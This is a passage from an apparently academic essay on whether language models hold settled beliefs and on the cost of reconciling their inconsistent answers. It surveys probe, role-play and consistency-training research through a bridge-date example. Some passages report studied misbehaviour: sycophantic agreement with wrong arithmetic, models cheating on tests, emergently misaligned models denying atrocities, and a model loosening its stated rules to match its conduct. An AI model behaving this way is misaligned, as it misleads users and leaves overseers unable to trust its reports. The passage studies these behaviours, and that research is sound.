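However, the experiments left out most of the things that make answers unstable. The prompts included no reversed questions, no user who disagreed and no assigned persona. They also covered only single yes-or-no decisions, and a model has many more chances to contradict itself in a conversation or a long piece of work.

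It is also unclear whether the models were reporting beliefs they already had. Each prompt contained all the facts of the case, so a model could have worked out a new estimate from them all 16 times and reached nearly the same result. An interpretationist would still call the estimate a belief, because it explains the model's behaviour, but the model would be forming that belief each time someone asked.

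The bridge question is harder in this respect because the prompt doesn't include the completion date, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training. Agreement about a patient whose details are in the prompt doesn't guarantee agreement about a date the model recalls imperfectly.

### Reading beliefs from a model's activations

Another approach is to examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on these activations, for example to separate statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. A probe that worked well could detect a belief without relying on the model's answers.

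*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.70 when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer. A probe trained on the model's activations gave only a 0.1 chance that "yes" was correct. Some researchers had concluded from gaps like this that models know the truth and say something else.

Liu and colleagues thought that this was usually the wrong explanation. They tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small by today's standards, on three sets of questions, and found three kinds of disagreement:

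- The model's answer was confidently wrong, while the probe was unsure.
- The model's answer was confidently wrong, and the probe was confidently right.
- The model's answers were better on some questions, while the probe was better on others.

A case would suggest that the model "knew" better only if the probe was confidently correct while the model's answer was confidently wrong. Such cases were common in only one of the three sets, where the probe also made many errors. Most of the time, the probe did better because its confidence matched how often it was right.

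Combining the model's answers with the probe's improved accuracy in four of the six tests. On science exam questions, GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time, the probe's 88.6%, and a weighted average of the two 90.5%. Liu and colleagues concluded that answers and probes draw on partly different routes through the model. That would fit the idea that a model's knowledge is fragmented. But averaging two noisy readings of a single belief would also improve accuracy, so the result doesn't settle whether the model has one belief or fragmented knowledge.

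The comparison also favoured the probe, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of question, while the model answered without such training. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets. They used only one prompt format in each experiment and expected better prompts to change the pattern.

The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann raised a more basic objection before proposing their four tests for an internal belief. They trained probes on the model LLaMA 30B, using simple statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. The probes worked well on similar statements. But when Levinstein and Herrmann inserted a negation, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", five of their six probes did worse than random guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data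 did not fix the problem.

They also tried a type of probe that learns from logic alone. It receives a statement and its negation, gives them probabilities p and q, and tries to minimise

(1 − p − q)² + min(p, q)².

The formula rewards a probe for being confident and for making p and q add up to 1. The probes did both almost perfectly, but they correctly sorted true statements from false ones only 50–57% of the time, when the lowest possible score was 50%. So a probe's outputs can be coherent without having much to do with truth.

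The confidence term also pushes the probe towards extreme probabilities, even if the model itself is unsure. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 score 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 score 0.0001, and training minimises this score.

Better data can fix some of these faults, but it is harder to rule out that a probe detects only whether a statement is widely accepted. To train a probe on labelled statements, researchers need statements whose truth they are sure of, and almost all of those are also widely accepted. A probe that had learned to recognise "most people believe this" or "textbooks contain this" could pass every test, but it would give the wrong reading whenever a model disagreed with common opinion.

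### Beliefs that hold up alongside other beliefs

Later studies use probes that avoid some of these faults, and they compare the readings with the model's behaviour. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used such probes in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* to study how well a belief holds up next to the model's other beliefs.

A model might give similar support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. The two true beliefs look equally strong when taken separately, but the belief about Oslo is more fragile because the model hasn't ruled out a conflicting statement.

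Dies and her co-authors measure this with *graded belief stability*. Take a statement P that the model believes, and consider all the other statements x in the same subject that it either believes or has no view on. The stability of P is

γ(P) = (number of x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (total number of x),

where Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the level of support a statement needs to count as a belief. If there are 1,000 other statements, and P stays above the threshold given 880 of them, its stability is 0.88.

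The idea comes from the philosopher Leitgeb, who required a belief's probability to stay above the threshold given *every* statement the agent doesn't reject. The graded version measures how often it stays above the threshold.

The measurement has four steps:

1. A probe reads the model's activations for each statement and estimates how likely it is to be true, false or neither. The "neither" category is for statements about invented things, such as the city of Norminsk.
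2. If "true" gets the highest probability, the statement counts as a belief. The lowest "true" probability among all the beliefs becomes t.
3. For each belief P and each other statement x, the model processes the sentence "Given x, P." Another probe, trained on sentences of this form, estimates the probability that the whole sentence is true.
4. The share of these probabilities above t is the stability of P.

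About half the statements contain a negation, so a probe couldn't do well just by responding to affirmative wording.

The study covered 12 open models released between February 2024 and March 2025. Typical stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word meanings and 0.71 for which drugs treat which conditions. Larger models were not consistently more stable than smaller ones.

The strength of a belief predicted less than half of the variation in its stability. After Dies and colleagues controlled for strength, the same statements still tended to be unusually stable or fragile across different models, although the correlations were modest. The overlap may reflect something about the facts themselves, or it may come from using the same statements and the same kind of probe for every model.

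Dies and colleagues tested whether stability affects behaviour by pairing beliefs of about equal strength but different stability. The model first judged each statement true or false, then a user challenged its answer three times. After each challenge, the researchers recorded how far the probability of the model's first answer had moved in either direction.

On average, the less stable belief moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. But the differences were small, with medians of about 1 to 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval was entirely above zero in only 11 combinations and entirely below it in one. So the result suggests a link between stability and resistance to pressure, but it is too weak to predict what a particular model will do when a user disagrees.

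The scores also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. When Dies and colleagues used another method, the ranking of statements was similar but most scores moved close to 1. The ranking is therefore more informative than the scores, and a score of 0.71 doesn't mean that the model lacks a real belief 29% of the time.

A low score isn't always a fault either. A model should become less sure that Oslo is in Norway if it accepts that Oslo is in Sweden. But most pairs of statements in the study are unrelated. The location of Surat is no evidence about the location of Palembang, and if many such statements can dislodge a belief, it is not very settled.

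These results support applying the four diagnoses question by question. The same model may have a firm belief about where a city is but be closer to in-between believing about what a drug treats.

### What happens inside a model during role-play

Role-play tests more directly whether a model can say one thing while believing another. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models speak as 15 characters from the past. Ten were historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five were typical people of an era.

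For each character, the researchers collected false claims that the character would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. They then used a probe to see whether the model's activations moved towards treating the accepted claims as true. On their scale, 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

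Instructing the model to be the character, or giving it up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the character's voice, changed what it said but changed the probe's readings little. Models that received the instruction answered in character every time researchers asked who they were, but internally they mostly still treated modern facts as true.

Training had more varied effects. One method trained the model on 300 examples of the character speaking. A more thorough method, Open Character Training, also taught it a written description of the character's outlook and had it describe itself in character. For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues included *emergent misalignment*, in which training on harmful material in one narrow area, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in many others.

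To test behaviour, they put a false claim in the model's mouth and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Movement towards "true" on the probe | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character speaking | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
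| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The last row uses different false claims from the other two, and its probe result is for the claims that moved the most, those that deny historical atrocities or praise the perpetrators, while its behavioural results cover a wider range.

The behavior of the model trained on examples is consistent with a single underlying belief beneath a performed role. It spoke as Darwin but usually gave up Darwin's mistakes after a single challenge, often without leaving the role. It defended *true* claims from the character's era 64.9% of the time, so it wasn't just giving in to the user.

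After Open Character Training, the model seems to have started to believe what its character would say. Its rate of denying modern facts that the character would have rejected also rose by 37.5 percentage points. If training has changed the belief itself, the model would no longer return to its old answer when it stopped playing the character. It could then be sincere but wrong, like a cigarette executive who has persuaded himself that his product is harmless.

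The strength of these conclusions depends on the probe, which Sturgeon and colleagues checked in several ways. The probe still separated true statements from false ones when they appeared in a chat format, although for Llama this worked only in the later layers. Its readings were also somewhat related to behaviour, as the model defended about 7% of claims with a low reading and 27% of those with a high one.

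They also checked whether the probe was only detecting what the character would say. They trained a separate classifier to pick out claims the character would accept, and it relied on an almost entirely different pattern in the activations. That answers one version of Levinstein and Herrmann's worry, but the probe could still be tracking what people commonly believe today.

The probe may also respond to how plausible a claim sounds. False claims from the character's era scored 0.43 after the model was trained on the character examples. Training had raised their scores by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38, well above the average of 0 for ordinary falsehoods. The model may have been less sure that these claims were false, or the probe may be measuring plausibility as well as truth. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may track something other than belief, and rely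 on probes and behaviour together.

### When Gemini is told that it is Qwen

An instruction can have a deeper effect than the role-play study suggests. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Google's model Gemini instructions that described it as Alibaba's model Qwen, then tried to get it to admit that it was Gemini.

Gemini kept saying that it was Qwen unless the researchers questioned it at length and gave it convincing evidence, or used contrived prompts that resembled attempts to make it break its rules. They concluded that the instruction had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, Gemini was sincere but wrong when it said it was Qwen.

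Other instructions had a much shallower effect. Smith and colleagues also gave Gemini scenarios from the MASK benchmark, such as one where it is a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. When they told it "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked it to describe itself, it almost always described itself as Gemini again. The same request also worked when the original instruction was "Pretend you are Qwen", and when the character was obviously fictional or otherwise implausible.

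Smith and colleagues considered whether Gemini was only obeying its instructions, and thought the contrast with "Pretend you are Qwen" counted against this. I'm less sure that it does. An instruction to pretend implies that there is a role to drop, but "You are Qwen" doesn't, so an obedient model given the second instruction would keep claiming to be Qwen when asked to stop role-playing. One of the instructions also specified what Gemini should say if a user asked about its background. All the evidence is about what Gemini said, so it can't show whether anything changed inside the model.

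Still, a change of belief would be reasonable here. Gemini can't discover by introspection which company made it, and must rely on its training and its instructions. Companies often use instructions to give models a name and a background, so the instruction is evidence, as a user's remark about a bridge can be. By contrast, an instruction to speak as Darwin gives a model no evidence for the luminiferous aether, and the model has read a great deal of physics that counts against it.

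The two studies seem to disagree, perhaps because an instruction is more likely to change a belief when it is plausible and the model has little other evidence, and more likely to produce a performance when it contradicts strong evidence the model already has. This is only a hypothesis, because the studies used different models and methods. One way to test it would be to probe a model for statements such as "I am Qwen" before and after the instruction.

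If the hypothesis is right, a model asked about an obscure bridge may be more like Gemini than like the model playing Darwin. It has little other evidence about when the bridge was finished, so a user who says "I think it was later" might change its belief in that conversation as well as its answer.

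## What it costs to bring the answers into agreement

The user's remark about the bridge may change what a model believes for the rest of that conversation, whereas the gap between 0.80 and 0.60 comes from the wording alone. If the two numbers don't reflect a single belief, the model has to settle on one before it can sincerely report a view that holds for both wordings. This takes almost no work with two answers, but it takes more as the number of answers grows, and more still when some of them may reflect evidence.

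### Reconciling two answers

Suppose the model treats its probabilities as fair prices for bets. It pays 0.80 for a ticket worth 1 if the bridge was finished before 1900, and 0.40 for a ticket worth 1 if it was finished in 1900 or later. Together the tickets cost 1.20, and exactly one of them pays out, so the model loses 0.20 regardless of when the bridge was finished.

To avoid this loss, the two prices must add up to 1. Many pairs do, but the one closest to the original prices is 0.70 and 0.30, which changes each by 0.10.

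The Brier score gives another reason to prefer this pair, one that doesn't depend on betting. It measures how far a set of probabilities is from the truth by adding up the squared errors, so a lower score is better.

| Probabilities for "before 1900" and "1900 or later" | Score if the bridge is older | Score if it is newer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
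| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 |

The pair 0.70 and 0.30 is more accurate than the original in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that whenever a set of probabilities breaks the rules of probability, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. But not every coherent pair is more accurate in both cases. Keeping the 0.80 and lowering the other number to 0.20 makes the model more accurate if the bridge is older but less accurate if it is newer.

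Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, apply Joyce's argument to language models. The argument only works for a system that aims at the truth, and they doubt that a model does so after pretraining alone, which trains it to match text that contradicts itself. If the text supports both a claim and its denial often enough, a model that matches it well may give each a probability above 0.5. They think later training can give a model the aim of truth, for example when human raters reward truthful answers, though they concede that raters can only reward what they themselves believe. A chatbot has had both kinds of training, so when it contradicts itself, it is hard to tell whether it is being irrational or has accurately learned contradictory text.

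They also propose measuring a model's degree of belief in p by asking "Is it the case that p?" and dividing the probability of replies that agree by the total probability of replies that agree or disagree. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.56, "no" 0.14 and evasive replies 0.30, its degree of belief is 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80. This definition doesn't require the degrees of belief in a claim and its denial to add up to 1. If they don't, the model has to do extra work to reconcile them.

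### Including the user's remark

The 0.25 that the model gave after the user disagreed is harder to include. The simplest approach is to average all three answers:

(0.80 + 0.60 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.55.

But three prompts are a tiny sample of the ways in which people might ask. The standard deviation of these answers is about 0.278. If other prompts vary as much, the number of independent prompts it takes to estimate the average to within 0.10, with 95% confidence, is

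n = (1.96 × 0.278 / 0.10)² ≈ 30.

Estimating it to within 0.05 would take about 120. Both figures are rough, because three answers are too few to estimate the spread well. Similar prompts also give less information than independent ones, since thirty paraphrases may all share a bias towards "yes".

Someone also has to choose which population of prompts to sample from. If every user is neutral, the average is about 0.70. If half of them say they think the bridge is newer, the average drops to about 0.475, and the model's best guess changes from "before 1900" to "1900 or later". Nothing inside the model determines which mix is right. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats its prompts as fixed settings that the experimenters chose, not as a random sample.

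Deciding whether two prompts are versions of the same question also takes judgement. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), a model learns to write paraphrases that expose inconsistent factual answers. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, judges whether each paraphrase keeps the original meaning, and the first model gets no reward for those that don't.

Averaging also treats the user's remark as another wording of the question, which is right only if the remark contains no evidence. Suppose the model starts at 0.70, or odds of 7 to 3, for "before 1900". To end at 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, it has to divide its odds by seven. By Bayes' rule, this is correct if users are seven times as likely to say "I think it was later" when the bridge is newer as when it isn't. A local historian might be that reliable. A tourist guessing from the ironwork might be only 1.5 times as likely to say it, which would justify a drop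 to about 0.61. If the user would have disagreed with any answer, the model should stay at 0.70.

The model therefore has to estimate how much the user knows about the bridge before deciding what to do with the 0.25. That estimate is a judgement about the world, so being accurate includes making it well.

Developers who train models to be consistent face the same decision. To discourage sycophancy, *Position* suggests pairing prompts that mean the same but reveal different user preferences, and requiring equivalent answers to both. Whoever writes the pairs has decided that the user's preference is not evidence about the answer. That is sensible for arithmetic, but it would be a mistake to train a model to ignore the historian.

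### Sampling and voting

The simplest way to consolidate answers is to take a vote. The model reasons about the same question several times with random sampling switched on, and the software keeps the most common final answer. If the answers are probabilities, the software can average them instead.

Repeating one prompt removes the variation that comes from sampling, but as the law school test showed, this corrects few of a strong model's mistakes. It doesn't remove the variation that comes from wording, because repeated answers to the direct question about the bridge would all be close to 0.80.

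*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that score a robot's progress on a task described in words. Averaging the scores over several paraphrases of the task made them more accurate and less contradictory, but some contradictions remained, and each score required several queries instead of one.

### Reconciling related answers

Two paraphrases only need to receive the same answer, but answers to related questions can conflict in more complicated ways. In 2021, Nora Kassner and colleagues published BeliefBank, an early system for resolving these conflicts. It stored a model's yes-or-no answers with logical rules that connected them, and a solver changed the answers that fitted worst with the others. ConCoRD, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues published in 2022, had a model propose several answers to each question, used a second model to estimate which answers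 contradicted each other, and searched for the best combination.

The bridge can illustrate the general approach. Suppose the model gives these probabilities:

- The bridge was finished before 1900: 0.70.
- Edward VII was king when it was finished: 0.60.
- Its designer was born in 1885: 0.65.

Edward VII reigned from 1901 to 1910, and someone born in 1885 was at most 14 at the end of 1899. So the first claim is incompatible with the second, and practically incompatible with the third. A solver goes through the combinations of true and false, discards the impossible ones, and multiplies the probabilities in those that remain. If the first claim is true, the other two must be false, and the product is

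0.70 × 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.098.

If the first is false and the other two are true, the product is

0.30 × 0.60 × 0.65 = 0.117.

This is the highest available, so the solver drops the claim the model was most confident in, because two weaker claims count against it. The resulting answers are perfectly consistent, but if the records show that the bridge opened in 1894, the solver has replaced a true answer with a false one.

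### Full coherence and local repairs

Three claims can be true or false in 8 combinations, and a hundred claims in about 10³⁰. Some methods avoid checking every combination, but nobody knows one that is fast in every case. Deciding whether a set of logically connected claims can all be true is *NP-complete*. This means that a proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one may take time that grows exponentially with the number of claims, unless a famous conjecture in computer science is wrong. Hofweber and colleagues mention this as one reason it is hard to test a large body of text for consistency.

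Using probabilities doesn't make the problem easier. In *probabilistic satisfiability*, each claim has a probability, and the task is to decide whether some probability distribution over complete descriptions of the world gives every claim its stated probability. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou proved in 1988 that this problem is also NP-complete. It is at least as hard as the version without probabilities, because setting every probability to 1 turns it into that version. Finding the nearest coherent probabilities is at least as hard as deciding whether the original ones are coherent, since the distance is zero exactly when they are.

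These results concern the worst case, and someone who asks about one bridge rarely needs a model to make all its beliefs consistent. Perhaps ten claims are directly relevant to the date, and a computer can check their 1,024 true-or-false combinations almost instantly. Reconciling the answers to paraphrased and reversed questions requires no search, as in the example where 0.80 and 0.60 average to 0.70.

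Local repairs can miss larger contradictions. Suppose a model gives three answers: the iron bridge is older than the stone bridge, the stone bridge is older than the railway bridge, and the railway bridge is older than the iron bridge. Any two of these answers could be true together, so a method that checks only pairs would miss the contradiction. People's beliefs probably contain many such contradictions too, and we don't usually call someone insincere for failing to find them.

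### Searching for answers that predict each other

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used local repairs to label thousands of claims as true or false without any correct answers to learn from. They looked for labels that the model could predict from one another. The score for a set of labels is

U = α × Σ log P(label i | claim i and all the other labelled claims) − (number of contradictions),

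where the sum covers all the claims and α sets how much predictability counts. The search goes roughly like this:

1. Label a few claims at random, typically eight.
2. Pick another claim, show the model the claims labelled so far, and choose the label that it finds most likely.
3. If this creates a contradiction, such as two different answers to one sum both being "true", try the consistent ways of labelling that pair and keep the one that scores best.
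4. Accept the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, accept it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
5. Return to step 2, sometimes picking a claim that already has a label.

Finding the best labels for more than a thousand claims is infeasible, but this search took an average of 2.0 to 3.9 rounds per claim in a test with 128 claims.

Llama models trained on the resulting labels also did surprisingly well, scoring 90.9% on a test about common misconceptions and 77.0% on checking solutions to school mathematics problems. Models trained on the correct labels scored 92.0% and 78.1%, and those trained on labels from ten-sample votes by GPT-4o scored 81.9% and 75.1%. This suggests that comparing answers across questions works better than voting on each question separately, although the comparison isn't exact because GPT-4o is a different model.

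In a check that bears on sincerity, Wen and colleagues compared the labels from the search with other sets that were equally accurate but had errors in random places. The models learned less from the sets with random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect that the labels from the search better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, the search was partly recovering views the model already had.

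The method could not recover views the model didn't have. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, the method did no better than guessing.

Such methods can improve accuracy without outside help. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to pretraining, when the model learned which answers tend to go together. The paper defines the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model would give all of them, one after another. As in the search by Wen and colleagues, each step takes little compute because it reconsiders one answer in light of the others, but the process is not guaranteed to reach the best set in a reasonable time.

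One of their examples shows that the most coherent answers aren't always the most likely ones. Suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that someone uses mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. The other 70% is split equally among four combinations, with mustard or something else on burgers and ketchup or something else on chips. Each combination has a probability of 17.5%, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair. But if the question is only about burgers, mustard has a probability of 35% and mayonnaise 30%.

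Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the agent's best guess, so "mayonnaise" would not be an honest answer to the question about burgers. A method that makes a model's answers consistent can therefore also make it give an answer to which it assigns a lower probability than an alternative.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train a model to give consistent answers. *Position* describes several ways to do this. One adds a penalty for inconsistency to the usual training objective, and another moves the model towards the nearest set of consistent answers, much like the move from 0.80 and 0.40 to 0.70 and 0.30.

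A model trained to be consistent can learn to ignore the question. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model penalised only for differences between its answers to paraphrases learned to give the same answer, such as "Yes", to every question. To prevent this, the researchers also had to train it on the correct answers.

Reinforcement learning can also reward consistency. *ConsistRM* (2026) rewards models for consistent judgements when they grade other models' answers. The training used no human labels and outperformed the methods the researchers compared it with, including one that treats the majority of a model's own answers as correct.

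*Self-CTRL* (2026) rewards agreement between what a model says about its own rules and how it behaves. Suppose a model claims to refuse a certain kind of request but actually complies. Training can raise the reward by making the model describe its rule more loosely, so that its report matches its behaviour, which resembles sincerity. Training can also raise the reward by making the model refuse, in which case it ends up keeping its word.

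Consistency does not reliably indicate good judgement, so rewarding it may not improve accuracy. Caspar Oesterheld tested the link in a small experiment in which models rated critiques on conceptual topics such as philosophy. He measured inconsistency by comparing each model's ratings of the original critiques with its ratings of 398 reworded ones. Across 32 models, inconsistency correlated at 0.38 with errors in judging the critiques, or 0.19 if he included one extreme outlier. Across 116 combinations of prompts and sampling settings for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent.

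The relationship is therefore real but weak, at least in this experiment. Measuring it also took many responses, because Oesterheld sampled each wording 20 to 40 times to separate real inconsistency from random variation. That comes to about 8,000 to 16,000 responses per model for the reworded critiques alone.

### Agreeing on a falsehood

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Africa and Mani gave open models various flaws, then applied seven kinds of consistency training across 602 runs. One flaw was sycophancy about arithmetic. If a user said "I think GCD(48, 18) is 8. Is that right?", the flawed model would tend to agree, although the greatest common divisor is 6.

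Training for consistency usually did not reduce sycophancy, which fell in only 25% of 174 runs across seven methods. One method trains the model to give the same answer when the user has stated a view as it gives to a neutral prompt, yet it raised sycophancy by an average of 10.0 percentage points. A related method, which matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers, raised it by 18.8 points.

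By contrast, both methods that compare neutral and biased prompts greatly reduced a tendency to cheat on tests. The one that matches activations lowered it in all 20 runs, by an average of 55.2 points. Africa and Mani suggest that the effect depends on how varied the flaw is. Pressure to be consistent tended to remove the cheating, which took many forms, but it strengthened the sycophancy, which followed nearly the same pattern every time.

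These models had artificial flaws, which limits what the results imply about ordinary ones. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in models that had only been pretrained but barely changed in those trained further as assistants (a decrease of 0.2 points). Other researchers had found that the same kind of training makes ordinary models less sycophantic, because their answers to neutral prompts are usually sound. So the training seems to spread whatever the model already does most regularly, even if that is a mistake.

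### How the work compares with being accurate

Consolidating a model's answers, like making them accurate, involves drawing inferences and weighing evidence. It sometimes also makes the answers more accurate, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

*Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*, an essay on training models to be coherent, gives the example of a model that writes a poor imitation of an author but can recognise, when shown the result, that the author didn't write it. The model has information about the author's style that it isn't using when it writes. Bringing the two abilities into agreement improves the imitation without new information about the author.

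Consolidation can stop once the answers agree, which a model can check by comparing them with each other, but their accuracy has to be checked against the world. *Position* makes this point about confidence, noting that testing a model's claim to be right 70% of the time requires an outside record of the correct answers.

Whether consolidation or accuracy takes more work depends on the question. Settling on 0.70 takes two prompts, or perhaps thirty if the model samples many wordings. Finding out when the bridge was finished might take one database search, or weeks in an archive if the records aren't online. If the records were lost in a fire, an accurate answer may be impossible to get, though consolidation would still take the same number of prompts.

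### If an agent has to consolidate anyway

Someone who argues that sincerity takes little extra work can accept all this and still reply that an agent has to bring its beliefs into agreement to act well. An agent that pays 1.20 for two tickets together worth 1 is acting badly, so a competent agent will already have fixed the problem, and sincerity would then take no extra work. Smolin and Wilder found that one latent belief predicts most of a capable model's decisions about a case, which supports this reply.

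That reply works when the same belief guides several connected actions. If an agent planning repairs to the bridge assumes nineteenth-century wrought iron when it orders parts and twentieth-century steel when it calculates the load, the repair may fail. The agent has to settle the question before it acts, and it can then report its conclusion to anyone who asks.

The pressure is weaker when the actions are separate. If one instance buys the first ticket and another buys the second in a different conversation, neither is certain to lose. If instances bought equal numbers of both kinds over many bridges, the incoherent prices would still cost the developer an average of 0.10 per ticket. But no single conversation would reveal the pattern, so no instance would have a reason to correct it.

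Acting well may also require less precision than reporting a probability. If an agent's decision depends only on whether "before 1900" is more likely than not, it will make the same decision at 0.80 as at 0.60 and doesn't have to reconcile the two. If the average over prompts is 0.70 and the spread is the same as before, about 8 prompts are enough to show that the average is above 0.50. For a user who wants the number itself, estimating it to within 0.10 takes about 30.

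Many questions people ask a model have no bearing on anything else it does. A model can write good software without using the date of a bridge. When someone asks about the bridge, the model may have to settle the question for the first time, because no earlier action required it to. A person who uses transparency similarly forms a belief by thinking about the subject.

Counting a model's answers among its actions doesn't show that settling on a sincere answer takes little work, which is what the defender's argument was supposed to establish. The defender might count them this way and conclude that a model that answers inconsistently isn't acting well. That fairly describes what we want from a chatbot, but it makes the reply true by definition, because the work of settling on a sincere answer now counts as part of acting well.

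Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model's answers agree. *Position* points out that the usual objectives score each answer separately, so a model can do well on them even if some of its answers conflict. Consistency may still emerge in a large enough model trained on enough varied data, but the remaining failures in the largest models suggest that it does not emerge completely.

### Paying once or paying for every answer

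If a model hasn't consolidated its beliefs through ordinary training, developers can either train it to do so or have it reconcile its answers whenever someone asks.

| Method | Extra work in training | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging over paraphrases | None | Several queries |
| Solving for related answers | None | Questions about related claims, then a search |
| Labelling claims with the search by Wen and colleagues, then training on them | A few rounds per claim, plus the training | None |
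| Penalising differences between paraphrases in training | Several wordings of each example | None |

The robot study compared the first and last of these. The researchers averaged scores over paraphrases, and they also trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with a penalty for scoring paraphrases of the same task differently. The training made the scores substantially more consistent and more accurate, and the model needed no extra queries afterwards. But the training also used the correct scores, so the result doesn't show that a model can become both consistent and accurate without supervision.

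When a model has many users, training it to answer consistently usually takes less computation than averaging its answers over many wordings of each question. Suppose developers train on 10,000 questions, each in 30 wordings, which makes 300,000 prompts. A model that instead averages over 30 wordings for every answer will have processed that many prompts after 10,000 answers. Training on a prompt takes more computation than answering it, but a popular chatbot would soon answer enough questions for averaging to use more in total.

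However, training can only resolve the inconsistencies a model has at the time. It can reduce a general tendency to say "yes", and it can reconcile what the model has learned about a particular bridge. When developers later correct a fact, they also have to make sure that related answers change. If they teach the model that the bridge opened in 1894, it should stop saying that Edward VII was king when the bridge opened.

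Training also can't settle questions about information that arrives in the conversation, such as a patient's test results or a pasted document. The model has to work out an answer on the spot, and different lines of reasoning may lead it to different answers. A user's belief that the bridge is newer also arrives this way. Developers could train a model to give matching answers to the direct and reversed questions, but it would still have to judge in each conversation whether it was talking to a historian or a tourist.

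## Reporting the variation instead of resolving it

A model with no settled view of when the bridge was finished may be able to avoid most of this work by saying so, just as Ruth could tell the interviewer that she hasn't made up her mind. The argument that sincere reporting takes little effort would then survive in a modified form, since an agent can either state its belief or say that it has none.

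How much work it takes to report the variation, and how useful the report is to the person asking, depends on what the model says instead of a plain answer.

### Four kinds of report

| Report | In the bridge example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention | "I don't know." | The model won't vouch for either answer |
| Probability | "I'd give 'before 1900' a probability of 0.70." | Which answer the model favours, and how strongly |
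| Conditional answer | "Probably before 1900, unless you have a source for the later date." | What would change the answer |
| Description of variation | "I give 'before 1900' 0.80 or 0.60, depending on which way round you ask." | How far the answer depends on the wording |

Abstaining tells the reader the least. "I don't know" could mean that the model has no information about the bridge, that its answers conflict, or that it is being cautious. It also hides that the model leans towards "before 1900" under both wordings.

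The decision to abstain can itself depend on the wording. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, let models answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns it on average

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. Under these rules, the bridge model should answer "before 1900" when asked directly, because it gives that 0.80. It should pass when asked in reverse, because its best answer has only 0.60. After the user's remark, it should answer "1900 or later", which now has 0.75.

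A probability conveys more than a pass, but the user can't tell from the number how the model arrived at it.

### Two ways to arrive at 0.55

The model's three answers averaged 0.55. A second model might have no information except that the bridge is made of iron, and give 0.55 however the question is worded. If both models report 0.55, the user can't tell them apart, but she should treat the two numbers differently.

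Suppose she finds an old postcard that is three times as likely to exist if the bridge is older. The second model has a settled degree of belief based on weak evidence, so she can update it directly. The odds triple from about 1.2 (0.55 / 0.45) to about 3.7, a probability of 0.79.

With the first model, she needs to know what went into the average, because the same number and the same postcard can justify quite different conclusions. If the remark that produced the 0.25 was a tourist's guess, she should discard it and start from 0.70, and the postcard raises that to 0.88. If the remark came from a historian who hadn't seen the postcard, she should start from 0.25, and the postcard raises that only to 0.50.

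A conditional answer deals with this well. The model can say "Probably before 1900, unless you have a source for the later date" and leave the judgement to the user, who knows whether she is a historian or a tourist. This is also easier for the model than estimating her expertise.

Conditional answers also suit ambiguous questions. If "finished" could mean open to traffic or fully built, the model can give a date for each. But conditional answers don't help with the gap between 0.80 and 0.60. The direct and reversed questions are about the same fact, so the model can't point to anything about the bridge or the user's meaning that would make one number right and the other wrong. It can only report that its answer depends on the phrasing, which requires information about itself.

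### Early evidence on self-knowledge

An instance of a model sees only one prompt, so to describe how the model's answers vary, it would have to know how other instances would answer other prompts. Ruth has the same difficulty after a single interview. Even saying "I have no settled view" requires some of this knowledge, because a model that answers 0.80 may have no sign that a different prompt would have changed its answer.

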